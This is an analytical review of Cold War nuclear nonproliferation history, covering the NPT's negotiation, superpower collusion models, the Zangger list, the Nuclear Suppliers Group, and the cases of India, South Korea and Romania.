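In a 1958 agreement, the United States offered Euratom's six member states loans, enriched fuel and a joint programme of power reactors, and let Euratom carry out its own inspections. But it tried to stop Euratom from building an enrichment plant, as the historian Leopoldo Nuti points out in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews of work on nuclear history. Such a plant would have ended Europe's dependence on American reactor fuel and brought its owners closer to a bomb. Britain stayed out of Euratom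 because it feared losing its technical lead in a shared programme, according to research that Eliza Gheorghe reviews in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015).

### French help to Israel

In October 1957 France agreed to build Israel a large reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and French companies supplied an underground plant for separating plutonium. International inspectors had no access to either. France, Israel and Britain had attacked Egypt a year earlier, during the Suez crisis, and pressure from both superpowers had forced them to withdraw. President Charles de Gaulle tried to end the help in 1960 but allowed French firms to complete their contracts.

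The Cato Institute's *Exporting the Bomb* argues that a supplier that relies on a superpower for its security will usually not risk angering it by helping a third country, while a more independent supplier has less to lose. France fits this explanation only in part. In 1957 it still belonged to NATO's military command and had American troops on its soil, but Suez had convinced many of its leaders that they could not count on Washington. The argument fits the French case better if dependence is measured by French leaders' trust in American protection rather than by formal alliance membership.

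France then grew more independent, testing a bomb in February 1960 and leaving NATO's integrated command in March 1966. Badalassi and Gloriant point out that West Germany was moving closer to the United States and Britain at the same time.

The United States discovered the Dimona reactor in 1960 and repeatedly sent scientists to visit it over the next decade. Lahti describes how the Kennedy administration combined these visits with support for Israel's security that stopped short of a formal guarantee. Israel never accepted full-scope safeguards, and by the late 1960s it could build a bomb.

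### West Germany and the weapons NATO shared

West Germany had promised in 1954, as part of its entry into NATO, not to make atomic weapons on its own territory, but it had not promised not to buy them or help make them elsewhere. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* attributes the country's interest in the bomb to fear of the Soviet Union, concern about its status and doubts about its allies. In 1957 and 1958 the West German defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, agreed with his French and Italian counterparts on joint nuclear work that included an enrichment plant in France. De Gaulle dropped West Germany and Italy as partners soon after he took power.

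The Eisenhower administration hoped to satisfy its allies by sharing American weapons. It placed warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war, while American troops kept custody of them in peacetime. Members of Congress who inspected the bases in 1960 found that American control had become dangerously weak at some of them, according to Nuti. The next proposal was the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. It would have given West Germany a share in a nuclear force but not a bomb of its own. The Soviet government saw it as a step towards a German bomb.

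Ireland had been asking the United Nations since 1958 for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the superpowers only began drafting one in the mid-1960s (Gibbons 2021). The American draft of August 1965 would have allowed a NATO nuclear force. The Soviet draft of September banned transfers through an alliance as well as transfers to a single country. This difference blocked the treaty for more than a year.

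Three decisions settled the dispute over nuclear sharing in NATO. By the end of 1964 President Lyndon Johnson had stopped pressing allies to accept the Multilateral Force, a proposed jointly owned nuclear fleet, although his government did not announce its end until later. In 1966 NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group, which gave West Germany a voice in nuclear strategy but no control of weapons. *The Persistent Legacy* describes this as a way of managing a German wish that the alliance could never fully satisfy. That autumn the American and Soviet foreign ministers, Dean Rusk and Andrei Gromyko, worked out wording that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them "to any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out a jointly owned fleet but did not address American weapons kept under American guard on allied soil. The United States told its allies that these arrangements could continue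 because no transfer would take place before a war, and the treaty would no longer apply once a war had begun. Soviet diplomats knew of this interpretation and did not publicly dispute it.

A dispute over inspection caused the next delay. The superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967 but left the safeguards article blank, because Euratom's members did not want the IAEA to replace their own inspectors. The compromise allowed states to make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. It opened for signature in July and came into force in March 1970.

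| Article | Applies to | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Transfer no nuclear weapons to anyone, and do not help other states make them |
| II | Other members | Neither receive nor make nuclear weapons |
| III | Other members; all exporters | Accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material; export only under safeguards |
| IV | All members | Keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and share technology as fully as possible |
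| V | All members | Make the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available cheaply |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| IX | All members | Counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967 |
| X | All members | May leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests |

Diplomats often describe the treaty as a bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in return for civil technology and a promise of disarmament. This bargain is better at explaining why many states could accept the treaty than why two rivals wrote it together. The disarmament article came from countries without nuclear weapons, and the first superpower drafts had nothing like it. On civil technology, Gheorghe reports the historian Dane Swango's finding that the United States conceded little, since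 it continued to decide each case according to its wider interests.

### Restraint on condition that the rival does the same

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the ideas of a bargain and a cartel. Its model has two superpowers and many other states. Most of the other states would rather go without the bomb as long as their neighbours do too, but a few want it regardless. Each superpower decides whether to let its friends arm and whether to take on the burden of stopping states that refuse to forgo the bomb.

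An ally that acquires nuclear weapons strengthens its superpower's side against the rival but becomes harder to lead. Colgan and Miller use the same risk to explain inter-hierarchy cooperation. In a roundtable on a book by Nicholas Miller (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Coe explains that if the United States lets its allies acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union will let its own allies do the same. The military gains then largely cancel out, and both superpowers have less influence over their allies.

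The superpowers can avoid this outcome if most states comply voluntarily, so that only a few need policing, and if each superpower trusts the other not to arm an ally while it holds back. Both must also care enough about losing influence to think enforcement worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman think this last condition was missing in the 1950s, when each superpower still expected to gain from letting selected clients have the bomb. In their account, trouble with France and China changed that. They call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private and to other states' disadvantage.

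A small repeated game shows how the conditions interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's own model. Each year, both superpowers choose whether to restrain their friends or arm them. Arming adds 5 points to a superpower's position and takes 5 from its rival's, but it also costs the superpower 3 points in lost influence. Restraint costs 1 point, for the pressure and reassurance that friends require. One superpower's yearly score is then:

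| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | −1 | −6 |
| **Arm** | +2 | −3 |

If the game lasted only one year, each side would do better by arming its allies, whatever the other side did. Both would then score −3, although both could have scored −1 by restraining them. If the game continues indefinitely, each side could instead restrain its allies until the other side arms its own, then arm them permanently. This threat is plausible because allies rarely give up a bomb once they have it.

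Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a superpower gives to next year's score compared with this year's. Permanent restraint scores −1 every year, which is worth −1/(1 − w) in total. Arming now scores 2 this year and −3 every year after, which is worth 2 − 3w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good as arming when w is 0.6 or more. At 0.8, restraint is worth −5 and arming −10. At 0.5, restraint is worth −2 and arming −1, so the agreement breaks down.

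In general, the required weight is 1 − (L − E)/G, where L is the influence lost by arming friends, E the burden of restraining them and G the military gain. If L falls from 3 to 1, the required weight rises to 1 and restraint never holds. This resembles the period when Moscow still thought it could arm China and keep its loyalty. If more states resist and E rises from 1 to 3, restraint fails again, so the superpowers needed most countries to comply willingly. A long delay before the rival notices cheating would also weaken the agreement, because the cheater would keep the gain longer.

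The history broadly fits, although the superpowers came to cooperate in stages. In July 1963, during the talks that produced a partial test ban, Kennedy had his negotiator ask whether Khrushchev would help limit China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, even though he had already cut off Soviet aid to it. The superpowers were much closer by 1967, when both were urging reluctant states to accept the same treaty text.

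### Which states joined, and at what price

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, starts where Coe and Vaynman finish. He treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer, leaving aside how they keep to a common policy, and asks how that buyer should persuade all other states to give up the bomb.

The other states come in pairs of rivals. If neither state in a pair arms, both score 0, and if both arm, each loses the cost of a bomb, c. A state that arms alone gains z − c, where z measures how intense the rivalry is, and its unarmed rival loses z. The buyer offers a reward for joining the treaty and threatens separate penalties for staying out and for joining and then cheating.

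To join and comply, a state needs a reward of at least z − c − d, where z represents the rivalry, c the cost of a bomb and d the penalty for staying out. With invented values of 10, 4 and 2, the reward must be at least 4. If a cheater has an even chance of escaping detection, the penalty for cheating must be at least 8. Doubling the penalty for staying out to 4 cuts the necessary reward to 2 but raises the necessary penalty for cheating to 10. Verdier considers this second, less intuitive effect important. Heavier pressure to join brings in reluctant members, who are the most tempted to cheat.

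The buyer must also choose between one treaty for everybody and separate deals. A treaty takes only one negotiation, but it gives every member the reward that the most reluctant member needs. Separate deals give each state only the reward it needs, but each one takes its own negotiation. Suppose that the first state needs a reward of 1, the second needs 2 and so on, and that each negotiation takes effort worth 3. For three states, rewards and effort total 12 under a treaty and 15 under separate deals. For ten states, they total 103 under a treaty and 85 under separate deals.

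The cheapest solution sorts states into three groups:

- **States that join on the treaty's general terms.** Mexico, Peru and Senegal had little reason to want a bomb and ratified quickly. Sweden had a weapons programme, but its prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired nuclear weapons.
- **States that need a private bargain as well.** Verdier puts most NATO and Warsaw Pact members here, along with Japan and South Korea, because a superpower promised to defend them.
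- **States that the buyer excludes and sometimes punishes.** Their price is higher than their restraint is worth to the nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel have never signed.

Verdier tested the model on when, or whether, 157 countries had ratified the treaty by 2002. A country in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 percent lower than a similar country without one. A superpower's promise of defence raised the rate by 71 percent. Richer and more populous countries, which could afford a bomb more easily, took longer. Latin American members of the Rio Pact, an American-led defence treaty, ratified more slowly than other states despite its protection. Verdier has no ready explanation beyond the region's difficult relationship with Washington.

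These results support the general sorting but are weaker evidence that guarantees were offered in exchange for joining. The United States promised to defend its NATO allies in 1949, almost two decades before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Allies may have ratified early because they felt safe, because Washington pressed them or because they already shared its view. West Germany also fits the model poorly. Its main rival was the Soviet Union, one of the states offering inducements to join, whereas Verdier's rivalries are between two states that both lack the bomb.

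### Pressure inside the American alliance

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) looks at West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that American protection was not enough to keep it non-nuclear. An ally under serious threat can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it wants a bomb as insurance. To stop it, the protector must threaten to leave if the ally pursues one and promise to stay if it does not. The threat works when the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces, as West Germany did.

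Gerzhoy's argument reverses part of Verdier's account. For Verdier, a guarantee makes restraint easier to accept, while for Gerzhoy it mainly gives the protector something to withdraw. Gerzhoy counts 12 of 27 American clients as having explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the argument persuasive, partly because several of these countries hosted large American forces and American nuclear weapons. Reassurance alone should have been most likely to work in those countries.

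The events of 1963 show the kind of pressure Gerzhoy describes. In January Chancellor Konrad Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with de Gaulle, who had just rejected an American offer of missiles and vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community. The Kennedy administration warned that American troops might not stay if Europe chose to act independently of the United States. The West German parliament added a preamble to the French treaty reaffirming the alliance with the United States, and in August West Germany signed the partial test ban.

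Lanoszka doubts that such threats explain as much as Gerzhoy thinks. If an ally wants a bomb because it fears being abandoned, threatening to abandon it should make it want one more. He expects allies to look mainly at whether American troops remain in place, and he considers economic and technological pressure more useful than military threats once an ally has started a programme. Miller notes in a review that Bonn began to show interest in nuclear weapons again when Johnson gave up the Multilateral Force, which suggests that troops and consultation had not fully reassured it. Gerzhoy partly answers Lanoszka's objection by pairing the threat with a promise, but this works only if the ally believes both at once.

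West Germany did not sign the treaty until November 1969 and did not ratify it until 1975. By the time it signed, it had a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group and a new chancellor, Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the East. These changes make it hard to attribute the final decision to American threats alone.

### How much the Soviet role mattered

Gerzhoy's explanation relies only on the relationship between the United States and the ally it protects. Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, also explains American policy largely without reference to the Soviet Union. Miller argues that China's 1964 nuclear test persuaded American officials that each new nuclear state would encourage others, so they could no longer let a few favoured allies have the bomb and hope to stop everyone else.

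Coe objects that one country's bomb cannot have made others nearly as likely to follow as officials feared, because the United States still stopped most countries from getting the bomb after China, Israel and India had it. He explains this by arguing that Moscow was holding back too. He notes that a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, which Johnson appointed after the Chinese test, recognised that American efforts would need Soviet cooperation. Kennedy had earlier worried that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with weapons. Coe also dates the change in policy earlier than Miller does. From 1961, after France's test but before China's, the Kennedy administration was discouraging allies from building their own bombs and tightening control over American weapons in Europe.

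This is good evidence that American officials took the Soviet response into account. It is weaker evidence of how much Moscow gave up in return. Most of the allies that needed restraining were American, since East Germany had no realistic prospect of a bomb and the Soviet Union had ended its weapons help to China years before the treaty.

The danger of a Soviet attack also affected West Germany directly. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) argues that the country's vulnerability to a preventive Soviet strike, and its allies' fear of one, helped keep Europe from becoming an independent counterweight to Soviet power. On this view, Soviet hostility restrained West Germany without any agreement between the superpowers.

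Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but disputes the reason. He thinks Germany was the main Soviet concern throughout, and that trouble with France and China mattered less than the superpowers' growing ability to destroy each other. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, sharing weapons with allies became too dangerous for Washington, and both sides wanted to stabilise Europe. He cites research by the historian Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat had described the treaty as "directed against the FRG" (West Germany).

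The illustrative game fits Nuti's explanation as well as Coe and Vaynman's. If Moscow would lose 10 points from a German bomb instead of 5, it will restrain its own friends whenever it gives next year's score a weight of 0.3 or more. Fear of a rival's ally and fear of losing influence over one's own allies therefore lead to the same treaty. Soviet behaviour towards other countries helps to distinguish the two explanations. In 1967 and 1968 Moscow resented India's criticism of the treaty because it might encourage West Germany to refuse to sign. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had already signed, and the Soviet Union did not criticise the test.

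## 1971 to 1991: nuclear suppliers agree on common export limits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged its members to export nuclear goods only under safeguards, but it did not list the goods. Article III covers nuclear material and any equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it. Exporters could disagree about whether a particular pump or steel vessel met that description, and a government that interpreted it strictly risked losing the sale to a more lenient one.

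The treaty had other gaps. Article III covered equipment but did not mention technical knowledge, such as the drawings for an enrichment plant. Members could sell complete enrichment and reprocessing plants as long as inspectors had access to them. A buyer outside the treaty had to accept only item-specific safeguards, which left the rest of its programme closed to inspectors. France, one of the main exporters, had refused to sign, so it had none of these obligations.

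### The Zangger list

Between 1971 and 1974, 15 states that exported nuclear goods or expected to met informally in Vienna to agree on a definition. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, the members wanted to carry out Article III "on a basis of fair commercial competition".

In 1972 the suppliers agreed on one list of materials and another of equipment. To buy a listed item, a state without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards on the resulting material and promise not to use it in explosives. It could re-export the item only to states that also accepted safeguards. Because a sale triggered safeguards, the two lists became known as the "trigger list". The Soviet Union negotiated the lists' contents directly with the United States. A British Foreign Office file, *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023), records talks in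 February and March 1973 in which Soviet diplomats asked for additions.

Members applied the list through their own export laws, and the IAEA published it on 3 September 1974. It still left out technology and did not bind France. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes a March 1974 report by a US government committee, written two months before India's test. The committee warned that suppliers might ignore the list if France undercut them, and it proposed talks on new limits for enrichment and reprocessing exports.

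### How India obtained its plutonium

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground and described it as a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor, which Canada had supplied as aid under a deal finalised in 1956. The United States offered 10 tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so India did not need an enrichment plant. India separated the plutonium at Trombay, near Bombay, in a reprocessing plant that an American company, Vitro International, had helped design. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the case in 1977, found that the company apparently needed no American licence to transfer this technology.

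India had refused to put its imported plants under IAEA safeguards and relied on separate arrangements with each supplier. A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy". If the Zangger conditions had applied in 1956, India would have had to accept IAEA safeguards on CIRUS and its plutonium, but the conditions would not have covered Vitro's designs.

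Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) explains how India obtained so much help on such easy terms. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian programme, encouraged suppliers to compete. France signed a cooperation agreement with India in 1951 and proposed building a reactor. India said that two other unnamed governments would probably take part, and a British official worried that his country was "running a bad third" behind France and the United States. In 1955 Britain gave India the designs for its first research reactor, APSARA, on terms that left India with more control than France had offered.

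India used the same method with the superpowers. Bhabha visited Moscow in July 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, and Indian officials neither confirmed nor denied a deal with the Soviets. After the Soviets made an offer that November, Indian officials told the Americans how generous it was. American companies later built India's first nuclear power station. Gheorghe thinks each superpower also wanted the sale because it feared the other would do too little to keep India from building weapons. The outbidding that Colgan and Miller describe would have led to much the same offers, so it is impossible to tell from the offers alone which motive mattered more.

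### French and West German sales, and the first London meetings

By the mid-1970s Italy, West Germany, China and others had joined the nuclear export market. France was negotiating the sale of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and in June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with reactors and with enrichment and reprocessing technology. American officials thought the safeguards on the Brazilian deal were too loose. France and West Germany were both allies of the United States, but they also competed with its reactor companies.

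Kissinger had been dismissive of the Non-Proliferation Treaty under President Nixon, but in August 1974 he approved approaching the other main nuclear suppliers. He chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference, and he wanted other countries to share the work so that the United States would not be "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". By December, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. West Germany would attend only if France did, and Japan had not replied.

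French diplomats feared joining what would look like a "cartel" of nuclear haves. Kissinger's advisers thought France could be persuaded. They reasoned that it did not want its standing reduced by more states getting nuclear weapons, had invested in enrichment plants whose future customers might otherwise build their own, and needed highly enriched uranium from the United States. France joined after Kissinger promised in April 1975 that the group would decide by consensus, which gave France a veto, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that meetings would be confidential. Gheorghe attributes French and West German participation to pressure from Washington and Moscow, but these concessions suggest that Washington had to bargain.

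Sources differ on when the Nuclear Suppliers Group was founded. Dawn's *What you need to know about the Nuclear Suppliers Group* gives 1974, the year the diplomacy began. The Hans India's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015) puts the first meeting in November 1975, but the seven founders had already met three times by then. The White House staff paper *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* dates the first meeting to 23 April 1975, while the National Security Archive dates it to 25 April.

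| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 or 25 April 1975 | Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany meet in London |
| 18–19 June 1975 | Second meeting |
| 16–17 September 1975 | Third meeting; dispute over full-scope safeguards |
| Early November 1975 | The seven complete a set of guidelines |
| 1–2 December 1975 | A working group settles the details of the trigger list |
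| 3–4 June 1976 | First of the 1976 meetings with new members |
| 11–12 November 1976 | Further talks on safeguards and enlargement |
| 28–29 April 1977 | Fifteen states attend |
| 21 September 1977 | The fifteen adopt the text that the IAEA later publishes |
| 11 January 1978 | Members send the guidelines to the IAEA, which publishes them in February |

Most of these dates come from declassified papers, including the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Status Summary of Nuclear Suppliers Conference and Relevant Bilateral Discussion* (1975) and the State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting, April 28-29, 1977* (1977).

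Full-scope safeguards divided the group from the start. Canada wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that accepted them. France replied that this would impose the treaty's obligations on states that had rejected it, as France had. The United States had included the idea in its first proposal but did not press it, because Kissinger would not risk losing the French. A British compromise satisfied nobody. The United States also proposed that suppliers always take part in running the enrichment and reprocessing plants they sold, but this became only a recommendation.

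The eight new members were Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland. According to the British file *Pages 20-23 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023), Sweden wanted to make the group's existence public at the June 1976 meeting, arguing that secrecy would make buyers suspicious. Others thought publicity would leave them less room to negotiate. The United States also asked for a lasting restraint on enrichment and reprocessing exports. Vest (1976) reported in *London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* that France supported the idea, while West Germany worried about its contract with Brazil.

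In 1977 the Carter administration reversed Kissinger's position and lobbied for full-scope safeguards. France and West Germany still refused, and French officials talked about leaving. The members agreed to publish the limits they had already accepted, partly to answer complaints from developing countries about a secret cartel. They did not meet again until 1991.

### The 1978 guidelines

The suppliers' guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978), apply to sales to any state without nuclear weapons. A buyer must promise not to use the goods for "any nuclear explosive device", which rules out explosions like India's even if the buyer calls them peaceful. The buyer must also accept IAEA safeguards on listed items, protect them from theft, and get the supplier's consent before passing on enrichment or reprocessing technology,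 heavy water or material usable in weapons.

The rules on technology closed the largest gap in the Zangger list. If a supplier transfers an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the knowledge needed to build one, the buyer must also accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it builds later. For at least 20 years, suppliers presume that such a plant is a copy. A country whose imported centrifuge plant began work in 1980 would have to accept safeguards on a centrifuge plant of its own that began work in 1995. The guidelines treat each enrichment process as a separate type, so a country that had imported a different process could build its own centrifuges outside this rule.

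Suppliers could still sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. They agreed to "exercise restraint" and to encourage buyers to accept joint ownership, and an imported enrichment plant could not produce uranium with more than 20 percent uranium-235 without the supplier's consent. The guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards, and because any change needed unanimity, France and West Germany could block the addition of that requirement.

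Several governments sent extra letters with the guidelines. Czechoslovakia and Poland announced, in almost identical words, that they would sell only to countries with full-scope safeguards. East Germany and the Soviet Union said they would keep pressing other suppliers to adopt the same rule. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted that their laws did not yet allow them to apply the technology rules fully. The similarity of the East European letters suggests that Moscow coordinated its allies' export policy, whereas Washington could not get France or West Germany to accept its position. The Soviet bloc also had fewer sales to lose under the stricter rule. American officials in 1974 did not yet consider the Soviet Union a major nuclear exporter.

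### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

Gheorghe uses the market to explain why only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. In the theory, the buyers are states that want either a bomb or to become "hedgers", which have an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could quickly supply material for one. The suppliers are governments that export nuclear technology, material or expertise, chiefly to win market share. The great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", try to stop the spread of weapons by limiting what suppliers sell and on what terms. During the Cold War these were the United States and the Soviet Union.

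Competition among suppliers lowers the price, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme. It encourages sellers to offer better equipment, such as larger reactors, which also make more plutonium. Above all, it discourages strict inspection, because a seller who insists on it may lose the contract. Even a buyer who negotiates with only one seller benefits, because both know that other sellers would like the business.

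Gheorghe uses a formula to illustrate the buyer's advantage. A buyer with ten possible suppliers who makes four of them compete at a time can form 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210 different groups of bidders. If four suppliers drop out, the number falls to 6!/(4! × 2!) = 15. In practice, no buyer would hold an auction for every possible group. The formula also leaves out a weakness of any cartel, which is that a state that wants one reprocessing plant needs only one willing seller.

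The great powers respond by forming a supplier cartel, whose members agree to demand full-scope safeguards and, with rare exceptions, not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology. Gheorghe considers a cartel more effective than sanctions, air strikes or threats to abandon an ally, because a buyer in an open market can replace whatever it has lost. When the great powers cannot form a cartel, they sell nuclear technology themselves to gain some influence over its use. Gheorghe interprets Atoms for Peace this way.

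Whether a cartel succeeds depends on how many great powers there are and how intensely they compete over security. A single great power can put pressure on every supplier without a rival's agreement. Two great powers can each supervise their own camp. Several find it harder to agree, and each may hope that another will handle enforcement. When there is more than one great power, intense rivalry makes cooperation harder because each has reasons to undermine the others. In Coe and Vaynman's collusion model, rivals also work together to restrain their friends, but Gheorghe adds the suppliers that the rivals have to control.

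The theory yields five predictions, of which history up to 2014 can test three.

| Great powers | Rivalry | Control of the market | Predicted spread of weapons | Period | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise | None | – |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–1974 | 7 |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise | None | – |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–1990 | 2 |
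| One | None | Very strong | Levelling off | 1991–2014 | 1, while South Africa gave up its weapons |

Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, using interviews and sources in eight languages, including documents from twenty archives. She counts a country as a supplier only once it has made a sale. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, and the few later sales came with strict safeguards. The number of states seeking a bomb or the option to build one also fell, from twelve in the late 1970s to one, Saudi Arabia, by 2014.

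### South Korea: a refusal by every supplier

South Korea got its first research reactor from the United States under Atoms for Peace, and Britain, France and West Germany helped to train its scientists. In the 1960s it invited bids for a power station, and the choice came down to British and American companies. The British reactor ran on natural uranium and would have made South Korea less dependent on American fuel. The American bid won with help from the US Export-Import Bank and political pressure from Washington.

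In 1969 the Nixon administration announced that allies in Asia would have to do more for their own defence. This alarmed South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, who decided to seek the ability to build a nuclear bomb. His government approached Canada for heavy-water reactors, which suited this purpose better than American ones, and France for a reprocessing plant. In early 1975 American analysts estimated that South Korea could have a nuclear weapon within ten years.

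The United States first offered South Korea a reprocessing centre that several countries would share. South Korean officials welcomed the idea, hoping to play the American offer off against the French one. The Americans then turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw if it received compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal, and the United States threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to give way in January 1976. Its scientists later tried enriching uranium in a laboratory but could not make enough for a bomb, and by 1981 President Chun Doo-hwan had ended the effort.

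South Korea had several possible suppliers but still could not buy what it wanted, as Gheorghe expects when suppliers act together. However, the suppliers' group probably played only a small part. The American papers that Gheorghe cites on the French promise to withdraw date from July and October 1975, before the group had finished its guidelines. Kissinger had also already assured France that the guidelines would not apply to signed contracts. Washington stopped the sale by pressing France, Canada and South Korea separately. American troops protected South Korea, and American loans paid for its reactors. This fits Lake's account of a subordinate state giving up something its protector opposed, although, given the threats, there is little sign that Seoul accepted Washington's right to decide.

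### Romania: a Soviet ally that bought from the West

Romania received a research reactor from the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but Moscow preferred to help Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland with nuclear power. Romania turned to Western suppliers and in April 1966 agreed to buy a small research reactor from Britain, after playing the British off against the French. In March 1967 the Romanian prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country would probably build nuclear weapons if it could. A month later Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist Party leader, told an Israeli communist that Romania had thought about building nuclear weapons with Israel.

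That December the Soviet Union offered Romania a power reactor. Romania would have had to use Soviet fuel and return it after use, so it could not have kept the plutonium. It negotiated with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany instead. Canada's offer was so generous that the head of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?" In 1976 Canada concluded a deal for five reactors of a type that produces more plutonium than the Soviet one would have.

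Romania also wanted hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from used fuel by remote control. It approached four West European suppliers to make the Americans move faster, and by 1976 it was discussing contracts with the United States. Jimmy Carter's election that November convinced the Romanians that American terms would become stricter. In 1978 they bought the hot cells from a French company, which offered a much lower price and less intrusive inspections.

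After that purchase Romania stopped buying nuclear technology from the West, because its leaders feared full-scope safeguards. In 1983 Ceaușescu ordered scientists to extract plutonium in the hot cells, and they succeeded two years later. But a full-scale reprocessing plant needed foreign help that Romania could not get. Ceaușescu fell from power in December 1989, and the new government chose a purely civil programme.

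Suppliers still competed inside the cartel, although Gheorghe presents Romania as another buyer that it defeated. Willing sellers became harder to find, but Romania made its most sensitive purchase in the year the guidelines were published, from a founding member of the group and on looser terms than the American ones. Romania abandoned the effort after the fall of the leader who had wanted it, so we cannot conclude that stronger export controls in the 1990s were the cause.

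India, the successful buyer, sought nuclear technology at a different time from the other two, but it also belonged to neither bloc and could accept help from both. South Korea depended on American protection, while Romania faced a Soviet government that wanted to keep control of its fuel. India might therefore have done better than South Korea even if both had tried to buy in the same decade.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

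The fall in the number of new nuclear-armed states from seven to two and then one is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the periods differ in length and the numbers are very small. The early period also includes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had all tested bombs by October 1952, when the market that Gheorghe describes had barely begun. Without them, four states (France, China, Israel and India) acquired the bomb in the 22 years from 1953 to 1974, and two (South Africa and Pakistan) in the next 16. An even spread of those six would have put about 3.5 in the earlier period and 2.5 in the later one, so the record shows little sign of a slowdown in 1975. Only North Korea followed in the 24 years from 1991. If these seven states had acquired the bomb at random times over the whole 62 years, there would have been about an 18 percent chance of one or none doing so in the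 last period. The figures for plant sales are stronger evidence, because they show a change in the market.

The role of superpower rivalry is also doubtful. Gheorghe treats 1975 to 1990 as a period of mild rivalry, although it includes the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the renewed arms race of the early 1980s. Gheorghe quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, who found that the superpowers cooperated on export controls throughout the Cold War regardless of their other quarrels. If cooperation continued when relations worsened, the intensity of the rivalry did not determine whether the superpowers cooperated in those years.

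The group of the 1970s also did not work much like the cartel in the theory. Governments decide on export licences individually, and the group takes no collective decisions on them, according to its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019). This contradicts Gheorghe's claim that one member's opposition is enough to stop a sale. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses newly released archives to argue that the group remained incomplete until the 1990s, and traces the delay to France. Plant sales therefore fell steeply after 1975 while the group had weak rules, and for most of the period it held no meetings. American pressure on individual suppliers fits that timing better than a cartel does.

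Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two simpler explanations. The treaty and the institutions around it grew stronger over time, regardless of the number of great powers. Suppliers also learned from experience, above all from India's test, which technologies they could safely share. Either would produce a long decline in sensitive sales. Early thinks that testing these explanations against Gheorghe's theory requires waiting, since only Gheorghe predicts that the sales will return in a world with several rival great powers.

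Many states also had no wish for a bomb. Gheorghe accounts for this by studying only states that wanted a weapon or a hedging position, and by taking their motives as given. But the number of such states also fell, and a cartel that blocks purchases does not explain why a government stops wanting to buy. Some may have given up because they could not buy the technology, as South Korea did. Others may have felt safer, changed governments or valued their treaty membership. Gheorghe believes that many of the twelve states of the late 1970s would have reached their goal without the suppliers' group, but sales figures cannot confirm this.

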